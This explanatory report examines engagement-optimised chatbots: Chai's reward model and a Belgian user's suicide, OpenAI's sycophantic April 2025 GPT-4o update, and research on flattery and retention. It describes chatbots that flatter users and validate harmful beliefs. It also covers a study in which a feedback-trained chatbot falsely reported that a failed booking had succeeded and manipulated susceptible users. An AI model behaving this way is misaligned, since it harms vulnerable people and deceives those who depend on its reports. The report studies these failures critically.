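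Star ratings helped much less. A reward model trained to predict which replies would get four stars, the top rating, lengthened conversations by 1.2%, but the margin of error was twice that size. Because 84% of ratings were four stars, they carried little information about which replies were better.

Behavioural data, by contrast, was plentiful. According to Chai's blog, the app served over 70 million replies a day, which gave the team about 6 million conversation endings and 14 million regenerated replies to learn from. Each tenfold increase in labelled replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a tenfold larger reward model added only 5. An app with many users could therefore improve its replies using data that cost almost nothing to collect.

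Computing costs limited how many replies Chai could draft at each turn, and the team stayed with four. Drafting 16 lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but the computing cost rises in proportion to the number of drafts. Slow replies also put people off, and an artificial delay of one second made conversations 3% shorter.

### What the labels imply for refusals and crisis referrals

Irvine and colleagues did not test how the reward model scored refusals or replies to people in distress, so what follows is an inference from the labelling rule.

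Suppose a user tells the captain that they have been thinking about suicide. In one of the four drafts, the captain gives the number of a crisis line and urges the user to call it. In another, the captain asks what happened next. If users often stop writing after they receive a crisis number, many such replies in the reward model's training data will be labeled 0, whether the users left to call the line or because they were bored. The model may then score the referral at 0.70 and the question at 0.90, in which case the app sends the question.

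Refusals have the same problem, and the combined label could make it worse, because a user who wants the forbidden answer may press the button for another reply. Nothing in the 2023 objective offsets this, since the score estimates only whether the reply is engaging and has no separate term for safety or for how the user is doing afterwards.

It is unclear how much this mattered in practice. A chatbot trained on novels may seldom have drafted crisis referrals, so the reward model may have suppressed few of them. Some people in distress do answer a referral, and it then counts as a success. The labels would also have discouraged some harmful replies, such as insults, because people tend to leave when a chatbot is cruel to them. The danger is in harmful replies that people welcome. Agreement with a user's despair might keep them writing for hours, and nothing in the labels would lead the reward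 model to score it lower.

### The death in Belgium and Chai's response

In 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man it called Pierre, who had spent six weeks confiding in a Chai character named Eliza. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) relayed the account of his widow, who gave La Libre the chat logs. Eliza professed love for him and jealousy of his wife, and the widow said it encouraged him to kill himself. She believed he would still be alive without it. De Standaard tested the same technology and found that it could encourage suicide (*Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide*, 2023).

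The reward model's role in the case is unclear. Pierre had become isolated and deeply anxious about the climate before he turned to the app, and the press accounts do not establish whether best-of-*N* selection produced the replies he saw. Chai's founders did accept responsibility for the chatbot's manner. Thomas Rialan told Vice it would be wrong to blame the makers of GPT-J, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's work.

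William Beauchamp, his co-founder, said that staff had worked around the clock to add a crisis message beneath unsafe conversations. This at least partly avoids the problem with the labels, because the app adds the message by rule, so it doesn't have to outscore other drafts. The message doesn't change the chatbot's reply, however. The updated app still gave Vice's reporters harmful information about suicide when they explicitly asked for it.

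### Safety as a way to keep users

In April 2023 the company published an experiment suggesting that safety and retention need not conflict. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) gave new users one of five chatbots and counted how many returned after 30 days. A version trained on user-suggested edits, with the unsafe ones removed, had 20.6% better retention than the original chatbot. A version trained on all the edits had 27.6% better retention. Adding a filter to reject this second version's unsafe responses raised the improvement to 34.5%, the highest of the five.

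This counts against any simple claim that safety measures drive users away, but the evidence is thin. The paper gives no margins of error, and if they were as wide as in the March tests, gaps of seven percentage points could be partly due to chance. The training filter looked for hateful, sexual and violent text, and a separate model trained to detect toxic language graded the results. A warm, polite reply that agreed with a suicidal user might have passed both. Lu and colleagues also judged how much moderation was best by its effect on retention, and the safest of the five chatbots did not have the highest retention.

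*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, June 2023) described further safeguards. Chai ran each new character through thousands of logged conversations and discarded it if a classifier flagged its replies. According to the paper, the company also screened uploaded images and kept logs so that staff could investigate complaints. The paper measured progress by the share of words in conversations that appeared on a list of terms for hate speech, self-harm, sex and violence. That share fell after major updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023. This measure is a poor guide to how well the chatbot handled a crisis, because a reply that names suicide to offer help could count as less safe than one that changes the subject.

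Engagement remained the main standard for new models, and *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls it the "main objective function". For each reply, the app picked one of three small models at random, and it still used the 2023 reward model method to choose among drafts. In the paper's 30-day test, this mixture beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both retention and time spent, with about a twentieth of the computation.

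### What Chai told the Australian regulator

By 2025, officials were asking what the company did about users at risk. In April, two US senators wrote to Beauchamp about the safety of minors (Office of Senator Padilla, 2025). In October, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, required Chai and three other companion services to answer questions about their practices from July to September. It published the results in March 2026.

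eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* lists Chai as one of three services that did not direct users to help after detecting self-harm in their messages. Chai's own answers are hard to square with that. The company said that when a message showed an intent to self-harm, a different model took over and provided "resources and de-escalation". eSafety did not test the services itself, so its report does not settle how often a user in crisis received a useful referral.

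If the replacement model worked as Chai described, it would fix much of the weakness in the 2023 design, because a crisis reply would no longer compete with more engaging drafts. Chai also told eSafety that it used a reward model to prevent harmful outputs, and that a "Family Friendly Score" helped to "penalize toxic outputs" during fine-tuning. The 2023 objective had no such penalty. The penalty's effect depends on how heavily it is weighted against engagement, and eSafety's report does not give that weighting.

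The company had the equivalent of 6.5 staff working on safety, some of them engineers who spent at most 40% of their time on it. It took no action against users it found to be under its minimum age. Since 8 March 2026, users in Australia have needed a paid subscription to chat with its characters. That will probably keep out many children, though a paywall doesn't verify age.

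## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: user approval outweighed testers' doubts

Chai trained its reward model almost entirely on what users did after each reply, whereas OpenAI trained ChatGPT on several reward signals, of which user approval was only one. In April 2025, OpenAI gave user approval more influence in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated chatbot flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

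Most public knowledge of the incident comes from two accounts. OpenAI published its own post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The other account is a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

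### How return rates became a measure of success

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's staff cared mainly about whether a new research demonstration impressed people. Nick Turley, who joined in 2022 to help develop commercial products and later became head of ChatGPT, also wanted usage data. In early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley told the newspaper that this was controversial and that colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

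OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company treats return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. That is a reasonable measure for an assistant, although some people may come back for praise.

OpenAI had warning signs before the April update. In March, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. At the time, the company searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for psychological distress, so it could not tell how common such conversations were.

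### How OpenAI chose the new version

Engineers built many candidates for the April update, each trained slightly differently. They wanted a model that was better at science, coding and less definable qualities such as intuition. They kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, then compared those in an A/B test. The winner was known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no figure for either effect.

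HH also went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge whether its manner seems right. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the newspaper that HH had felt off because its replies did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users in exaggerated terms. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

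The formal tests did not reveal the problem. Offline evaluations, which run a model on a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, but a flattering chatbot can harm people who have no bad intentions. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although avoiding it was part of the Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave.

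OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against the impressions of a few testers. It later said it launched HH because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model".

### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on 24 April and finished the next day. Altman announced that the update had improved ChatGPT's intelligence and personality, but users immediately complained that it gave unearned praise. As a joke, someone proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the plan had potential.

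Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected more serious reports. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." These examples come from users, and some were trying to provoke absurd replies. But OpenAI accepted that, besides flattering users, the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

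By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday 28 April it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Altman said on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and would probably reach paying users later that day, Fortune reported.

The restored version, called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its replies as more balanced, but Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of those updates, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. GG was also better than older versions at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. Keeping GG is therefore weak evidence of engagement pressure, because the company had a separate reason to keep a model it knew to be flattering. OpenAI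 did adjust the system prompt of the version that stayed in use, but its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the tests and safeguards for a later model, acknowledged that system prompts affect replies less than further training does.

### How more weight on approval can reverse a ranking

During this stage of training, the model writes replies to a prompt, and several reward signals score them on whether they are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. Each signal has a weight that sets how much it counts. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

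Suppose a user wants to spend their savings on a shop selling hand-painted umbrellas and asks ChatGPT for an opinion. A candid reply points out that the shop would need to sell 40 umbrellas a day to pay the rent. A flattering reply calls the plan visionary. If *P* is a reply's score on the primary signal, *U* is its score for user approval and *w* is the weight on approval, the total reward is:

*R* = (1 − *w*) × *P* + *w* × *U*.

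The numbers below are illustrative. OpenAI's post-mortem does not give the real scores or weights.

| Reply | Primary signal *P* | User approval *U* | Reward if *w* = 0.2 | Reward if *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The candid reply scores higher overall when approval has a weight of 0.2 and lower when the weight is 0.5. The ranking reverses once *w* passes one third, even though the replies are the same and the candid one still scores higher on the primary signal. Unlike Chai's choice among drafts, this kind of training changes the model itself, so a preference for flattery could spread to unrelated conversations.

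The same arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless individually can cause problems together. Suppose *w* starts at 0.2 and two changes each add 0.1. With either change alone, the candid reply still scores higher (0.71 to 0.69), but with both, the flattering reply does (0.72 to 0.68). OpenAI often tests small adjustments separately and then combines them. In its early assessment, better use of feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

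User ratings are still useful, and a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people rate a reply when they read it, and the umbrella seller won't discover the problem with the rent until months later. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Training may not have been the only cause. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI quoted by Georgetown Law, said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

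User preferences also influenced GPT-4o through a training method that staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. ChatGPT asked users to choose between two replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Prerelease versions that relied heavily on such signals showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. The report is about GPT-4o in general, not HH specifically, but it suggests that this training could make a model more popular without making it measurably more capable.

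### Where the two accounts differ

The post-mortem and the newspaper agree that test users liked HH, that some testers had doubts and that user feedback had too much influence on training. They differ on several points that matter for judging OpenAI's motives.

| Question | OpenAI's post-mortem | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Did test users return more often? | Gives no result | Yes, according to four employees |
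| Had testers identified sycophancy before launch? | Not explicitly | Yes, according to three employees |
| Was the restored version sycophantic? | Calls it "more balanced" | Yes, citing Altman's post |

The post-mortem lists "usage patterns" among the things OpenAI's A/B tests generally measure, along with thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, but it doesn't say how HH affected usage or whether that influenced the launch. The claim about daily returns therefore depends on the newspaper's sources, four employees. Their account is good evidence that the test found such a result, but it doesn't establish how much the result counted in the decision to launch, since users also preferred HH.

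The disagreement over testers is harder to resolve. OpenAI says that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and that they did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed the problem on Slack but never raised it in the formal review. The people who approved the launch knowingly accepted a risk if they had read those messages, but they had much less to act on if they had heard only that HH felt "slightly off".

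Neither account says who made the final decision, and Georgetown Law's brief, by four former US government technology officials, lists this among its open questions. Internal records may eventually show who it was. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena that covers both sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

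### Pursuit of engagement, measurement error or a missing test

The case that OpenAI deliberately pursued engagement starts with how often users returned. The product team had made return rates an important measure, HH did well on them, and OpenAI released HH despite its own testers' doubts. The Model Behavior team had also complained that HH was too eager to prolong conversations, as one would expect of a model designed to increase use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries conclude that "performance metrics won out over vibes".

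However, no public document shows that OpenAI set out to make ChatGPT flattering so that people would return. The new training signal measured approval, not visits or time spent. OpenAI also withdrew HH within days, even though the employees said it had improved return rates. The withdrawal shows that a good A/B test result was not enough to keep a version in use, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI was indifferent to engagement, because public ridicule could have driven users away.

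OpenAI's own explanation is closer to measurement error. The company treated users' approval as a sign that the model was helping them, both in training and in the A/B test. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a test that measures approval, even if it has learned to flatter. Choosing the most popular of several candidates may have made matters worse, since the most flattering one had an advantage.

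Averages can also hide serious harm. If 1,000 people try a new version and 30 more than usual return the next day, the result looks good even if the chatbot has encouraged one person to stop taking medication. A test on a small number of users also may not predict the reaction to a full release. Someone may be pleased when ChatGPT calls their idea brilliant, but less pleased after seeing that it has told many other people the same thing.

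The error was avoidable, though. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it in connection with GPT-4o "for a while". Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI was working on its own tests but had not made them part of its launch process.

*Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* argues that OpenAI missed the problem because it "hadn't run the right tests", but asks what those tests would have shown. It is also unclear how OpenAI would have responded to a bad score, since it did not yet treat personality problems as a formal reason to block a launch and had gone ahead despite its testers' warnings. Georgetown Law points to a Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing that month. Haste might have contributed, but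 no public evidence connects those cuts to HH.

On balance, the evidence suggests that OpenAI made a measurement error it could have caught, then made it worse by trusting user data over staff judgement in its launch process. Engagement pressure probably contributed, because the data included return rates, but OpenAI might have released HH anyway because users preferred it. A better test of OpenAI's motives would be how it treated a candidate that users preferred but returned to less often.

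### What OpenAI promised and what it did later

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to:

- treat hallucination (inventing facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good;
- give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing;
- add sycophancy tests to the launch process and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
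- let volunteers try some models before release;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer several default personalities. By late 2025, users could choose personalities such as "candid" and "quirky".

At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Eight days later, the *GPT-5 System Card* reported sycophancy scores, on which lower is better. On a fixed set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The card gives no score for HH, the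 April update, so outsiders still can't tell how much more sycophantic it was than the versions before and after it.

OpenAI had also begun to use a sycophancy score as a reward signal. In the umbrella example, suppose a grader rates the flattering reply 0.8 for sycophancy and the candid one 0.1, and training subtracts a fifth of that rating from each reward. Even with the weight on approval at 0.5, the candid reply now earns 0.63 and the flattering one 0.59. This directly addresses the April fault, but it depends on how well the grader detects sycophancy. A model might learn to avoid the obvious praise that a grader detects but still agree too readily in subtler ways. If OpenAI used a similar grader to test the finished model, the test would miss the same behaviour.

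OpenAI has published less about sycophancy in 2026. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers the default model released in May, gives no sycophancy score in its sections on safety, health and bias. Sycophancy has no heading in the contents lists of the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) from July or *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update for ChatGPT. The seven-point safety overview in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) doesn't mention it. OpenAI may still run the test internally, but these documents don't show whether GPT-5's improvement lasted.

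The July card covers two related tests, in which a patient suggests a diagnosis or a user suggests the answer to a moral question. They measure whether a second model can detect the suggestion's influence in the first model's written reasoning, not how often the first model follows the suggestion.

OpenAI has made clearer progress on emotional reliance, which the post-mortem had described as a research topic not yet part of the launch process. The company's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation for it in October 2025, and the 2026 cards for ChatGPT's default models include tests with simulated users in long conversations. These evaluations only partly make up for the missing sycophancy scores, because a chatbot can praise a bad business plan without encouraging emotional reliance.

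OpenAI has also improved its offline testing. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff take recent conversations, remove the old model's final reply and have a candidate model write a new one. Before the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking, they recorded predictions for how often 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour would occur. Across several GPT-5 models, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 in 100,000.

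This method can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a test for, and it doesn't depend on whether users liked the reply. But the announcement's text doesn't say whether sycophancy was among the 20 behaviours. Because the candidate writes only the last reply, the method could also miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation with the new model.

The promise to block launches is the hardest to check because companies rarely announce the versions they reject. The August 2026 update is a partial test. On a deliberately difficult self-harm evaluation, 90.1% of the new model's replies were acceptable, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the previous default model. OpenAI released the new model anyway, saying that experiments with real users had found no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance.

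In 2026, as in April 2025, OpenAI had a warning before launch and went ahead after a reassuring result from real users. But this time the company checked for harmful replies, instead of relying on signs that users liked the model. The new model also scored higher on the self-harm evaluation than the default model had in early May. OpenAI disclosed the decline on the day of the release, as it had promised to do with known limitations.

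## Do people come back to chatbots that flatter them?

OpenAI's flattering April 2025 update scored well on daily returns, according to four employees, but it also differed from the other candidates in ways besides flattery, so its score can't show that flattery brought people back. Three things have to be true for training on people's preferences to bring them back through flattery: they prefer flattering replies, the training makes a model more flattering, and the flattery makes them return. Experiments show clearly that people tend to prefer agreement, and simulations show that training on approval can produce it. It is less certain that flattery makes people return, because most studies measured people's stated plans instead of their visits.

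### People like a chatbot that takes their side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed what the person had done about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved. Participants then gave ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

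| Rating | Effect of the flattering version, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
| Willingness to repair the quarrel | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +0.43 | 0.23 to 0.62 |
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | +0.45 | 0.22 to 0.68 |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

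People had a higher opinion of the flattering chatbot even though it left them less willing to make peace. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after flattering ones.

In another of the experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply. The researchers varied the reply's content and tone. Replies that agreed with people made them more willing to return for advice, but a warm, human-like tone had no significant effect.

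Commercial chatbots often agree with their users. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

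The main weakness of the experiments is that the comparison chatbot disapproved of what people had done, so participants may have been avoiding criticism more than seeking praise. The researchers had considered a neutral version but found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to have three short conversations about a personal problem, one each with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order. To keep the neutral chatbot from flattering people, a second pass of the model removed validating language from each of its replies. When asked which chatbot they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the flattering one, compared with about a third expected by chance.

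Participants who chose the flattering chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice is better evidence of a preference for flattery, since a neutral alternative was available. But 45.4% of participants chose one of the other two chatbots, and everyone chose after only three exchanges with each.

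### How training on approval can produce manipulation

Researchers had linked flattery to training before ChatGPT's 2025 update. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, credit Sharma and colleagues (2023), among others, with showing that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs. That earlier work also gave some evidence that training on human ratings contributes to this tendency.

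Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot is trained on ratings from its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, then repeated the process with the updated version until approval stopped rising.

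Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence if those users rewarded encouragement. It also learned to win approval in ways other than flattery. In another test, it tried to book travel with a tool that returned an error. Users tended to rate it poorly if they heard about the error, so the trained chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip.

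The researchers then made most users resistant to manipulation. Each conversation began with background on the user that implied they were either independent, or gullible and over-reliant on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the rest appropriate advice.

Even such a small group can matter. Suppose that 98 of 100 users rate honest advice 0.8 on average and encouragement 0.3, while the other two rate honest advice 0.2 and encouragement 0.9.

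| What the chatbot does | Score from 98 users | Score from 2 susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone honestly | 78.4 | 0.4 | 78.8 |
| Encourages everyone | 29.4 | 1.8 | 31.2 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 78.4 | 1.8 | 80.2 |

Encouraging every user would sharply lower the chatbot's ratings, but encouraging only the two susceptible users produces the highest total. This raises average approval by less than 2%, so a company that tracked only the average could easily miss the change.

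Standard tests could also miss the manipulation, because the manipulative models often scored no worse for sycophancy or toxic language than they had before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

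These results show what training on approval can do, but not how often it has these effects in commercial products. The researchers wrote the rules by which simulated users rewarded bad advice, and acknowledge that this feedback doesn't represent real users in every setting. The background descriptions also made susceptible people easier to recognise than they might be in ordinary conversation. OpenAI partly blamed the flattery in its 2025 update on a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which is evidence that a milder form of the problem occurs in practice.

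A company may also end up with a flattering chatbot without rewarding it for winning users' approval. *Engagement-Optimized Care* cites more recent work by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them substantially more sycophantic. The effect was stronger when users disclosed that they were vulnerable.

### Three or four weeks with the same chatbot

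A preference for flattery after one conversation may not last, so Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. They randomly assigned people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was weaker in the flattering group. The gap between how inclined they were to ask people and how inclined they were to ask the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a 7-point scale. The flattering group also felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks. They were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent just as much time with other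 people.

The study's closest measure of retention was how many people dropped out. About 84% of people in the chatbot groups finished all 12 conversations, with no significant difference between the flattering, neutral and challenging versions. Payment may have hidden any effect of flattery on retention. Participants earned money for their time and a $10 bonus for finishing, so even those who found their chatbot irritating had a good reason to come back.

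A British trial suggests that people find a friendly chatbot less appealing over time even as they grow more attached to it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes how 2,028 adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed personal interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant.

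After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People found the warm versions less engaging and liked the cold ones more than they had at first. They rated the two almost equally helpful throughout.

The desire for more contact did not fade in the same way. Users of the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month their desire for future AI companionship was about 6 points higher. Kirk and colleagues compare this to how people forming a habit can keep wanting something even as they like it less. In 23% of participants, attachment grew while enjoyment declined.

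If this pattern holds for flattery, tests lasting a few days will overestimate how much people enjoy it in the long run. They may still predict that people will return, because people can keep wanting something after they stop enjoying it. But the trial varied how much the chatbot sought a relationship, not how much it flattered, and a chatbot can be affectionate while still telling someone that they are wrong. The study also scheduled the daily conversations, so it measured whether people wanted to return but not whether they would choose to.

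### Romance and long conversations in the chat logs

Chat logs record how people use chatbots when no one sets them a schedule. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to chatbots. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label each message for 28 features, such as romantic interest or a claim that the chatbot was conscious. In a sample they checked, the model's labels matched the human majority 78% of the time.

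They then estimated how many more messages followed a message with a given feature. The remaining conversation was more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side, and over 50% longer after the chatbot implied that it was conscious. Conversations also tended to run longer after the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance, which is much closer to flattery than romance is.

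The method makes it hard to tell whether romance prolonged anything. The analysis controls for a message's relative position in the conversation. If a conversation has *L* messages and a given message is a fraction *p* of the way through, the number still to come is:

remaining messages = (1 − *p*) × *L*.

A 40-message conversation has 20 messages left at its midpoint, while a 400-message one has 200. So if romance were simply more common in long conversations, it would appear to predict that more messages remain. The paper acknowledges that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it.

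Users often took an active part in the romance. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to do the same within its next three messages. The logs therefore can't separate the effect of the chatbot's words from the effect of the user's own feelings.

The sample is another problem. The researchers recruited people who had been harmed, many of them through a support group, and left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. They had no comparison group of people who used chatbots without trouble. Someone using a chatbot for work might leave if it declared its love, but would be unlikely to appear in the study. A long conversation is also different from a return visit, since someone can talk all night and never open the app again.

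### The heaviest users in the OpenAI and MIT study

Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied a more typical group in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

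People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month, saw less of other people, were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and showed more signs of compulsive use. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for each person's scores at the start of the study.

The participants chose how long to talk, so this result doesn't show that longer use caused the harm. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and so used ChatGPT more. Loneliness fell slightly on average over the month, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the holidays, was responsible.

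The random assignment gives better evidence about time spent. People assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 minutes for the neutral voice and 4.35 minutes for text. The expressive manner may have added about half a minute a day, though the two voices also differed in what they said. Text users averaged less than the five minutes the study had asked for, which suggests that many participants were completing a task rather than chatting for its own sake.

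The engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes. For the same amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. Among heavier users these advantages tended to disappear, and the neutral voice had more worrying results than the engaging one, with less socialising and more compulsive use than text. A design that increases use therefore does not necessarily do the most harm per minute.

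### Users who notice the flattery

Many people find open flattery irritating. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025, after OpenAI withdrew its April update. Users complained about replies that opened by calling an ordinary question "beautiful" or "perfect". Some distrusted the offers of further help at the end of replies, which they saw as a way to keep them talking.

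Users also found ways to test for flattery. One proposed deliberately flawed business ideas, and ChatGPT supported them anyway. Others gave the same prompt to a competitor's chatbot, pretended to be a different person, or reworded a question to see if the answer changed.

By an automated word count, about 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy. That figure is weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general, because the researchers had searched for posts using words related to flattery. The forum also overrepresents people who care enough about ChatGPT to discuss it. Someone who found it tiresome and stopped using it would probably not post there.

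Some of the critics changed their prompts instead of leaving, telling ChatGPT to adopt a stricter persona or giving it blunt instructions. Noshin and colleagues also cite a study in which some people responded to sycophancy by relying on AI less, and experiments in which flattery reduced trust when the chatbot was also very friendly. Cheng and colleagues found a hint of a similar effect, as flattering replies raised trust in the chatbot's integrity less when their tone was warm and human-like.

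Some Reddit users welcomed the flattery. People dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation sometimes sought out affirming replies and described them as a source of support. A chatbot that argued with everything might serve these users worse, as well as being less popular with them.

People also tend to object to flattery only when they recognise it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The Reddit complaints were often about obvious praise, but a chatbot can also flatter someone by agreeing with their account of a quarrel, without complimenting them. A company could therefore remove the gushing first sentence and satisfy many of its critics while leaving the more persuasive flattery in place. The British trial supports this, since people liked a moderately warm chatbot best and reacted against the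 most intense version.

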